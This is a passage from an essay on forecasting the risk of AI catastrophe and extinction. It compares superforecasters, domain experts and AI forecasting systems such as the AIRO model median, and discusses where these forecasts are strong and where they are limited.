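The method shows which decisions depend on settling the dispute. For the middle rule, both combined estimates (1.07% and 1.69%) are above the threshold, but 1.07% is so close to it that slightly different weights would reverse the decision.

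Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the cost column is as speculative as the probabilities. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives, every rule passes at any probability above zero. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The table avoids that result only because it assumes the government has already decided how much avoiding a given increase in extinction risk is worth.

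### AI as a third forecaster

AI forecasts might seem to avoid the choice between domain experts and generalist forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that superforecasters clearly beat the best language models on 200 questions. Superforecasters still led in October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

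The AI forecasts of catastrophe that the Institute began publishing that September come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO uses the four models with the highest scores on a general index of AI ability, taking only one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each week, every model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with short reasons. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

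| Median forecast on September 10, 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of people | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Harford's October column reports a probability of less than 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, so the median may have fallen since the launch. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the combined forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed unusually fast AI progress over the next six months.

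These figures are for catastrophe, not extinction. If 18% to 25% of AI catastrophes ended in extinction, as the XPT medians imply, the models' 12.3% would mean a 2% to 3% chance of extinction by 2100. That is close to the experts' estimate, but the conversion relies on human guesses from 2022 about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction, which nobody knows how to judge.

How much weight the models deserve depends partly on how solid their record is. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares new AI systems with a single round of forecasts from July 2024, made by superforecasters working largely alone. Some questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, were also very unlike the novel events that matter here. Good Judgment's claim that professionals still lead AI by a large margin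 in Metaculus's contests is out of date. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead has shrunk from 20 points per question in mid-2025 to 0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

A more relevant complaint is that AI systems may get their accuracy from prediction markets. On some ForecastBench questions, the systems see the current market price, which already combines many people's views. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that by August none of the benchmark's 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had beaten the prices after correction for multiple comparisons.

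No market offers an informative price for extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet. The nearest substitutes are the published forecasts of experts and superforecasters, which the AIRO models can find on the web. If the models rely on those forecasts, adding the models' median to the other two would count the same opinions twice. The models don't simply repeat the forecasts, since their medians for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 are more than double those of LEAP's experts, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Developers also train models in how to discuss AI's dangers, which could push their answers up or down.

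AI forecasters have two further weaknesses that matter for estimating the risk of AI extinction. Estimating it step by step requires conditional forecasts, and in tests about a year ago, AI models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The specialists Alexander consulted thought in November 2026 that the models were still behind top superforecasters. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that OpenAI announced a solution in September.

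AI models have one clear advantage in that they don't get tired. Researchers can ask a model the same question as a percentage and as "1 in X," with common examples and with rare ones, and check whether its answers agree. They can also ask for hundreds of conditional forecasts and check whether they are consistent with each other. These tests can reveal inconsistent forecasts, but they can't establish that consistent ones are correct.

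The Forecasting Research Institute is also testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, so they learn the true probability of each outcome and what caused it. This should show how much accuracy the models lose on conditional and causal questions. But replaying the game creates a long record of outcomes, which AI extinction lacks, so a good result wouldn't show that the models can forecast an event without such a record.
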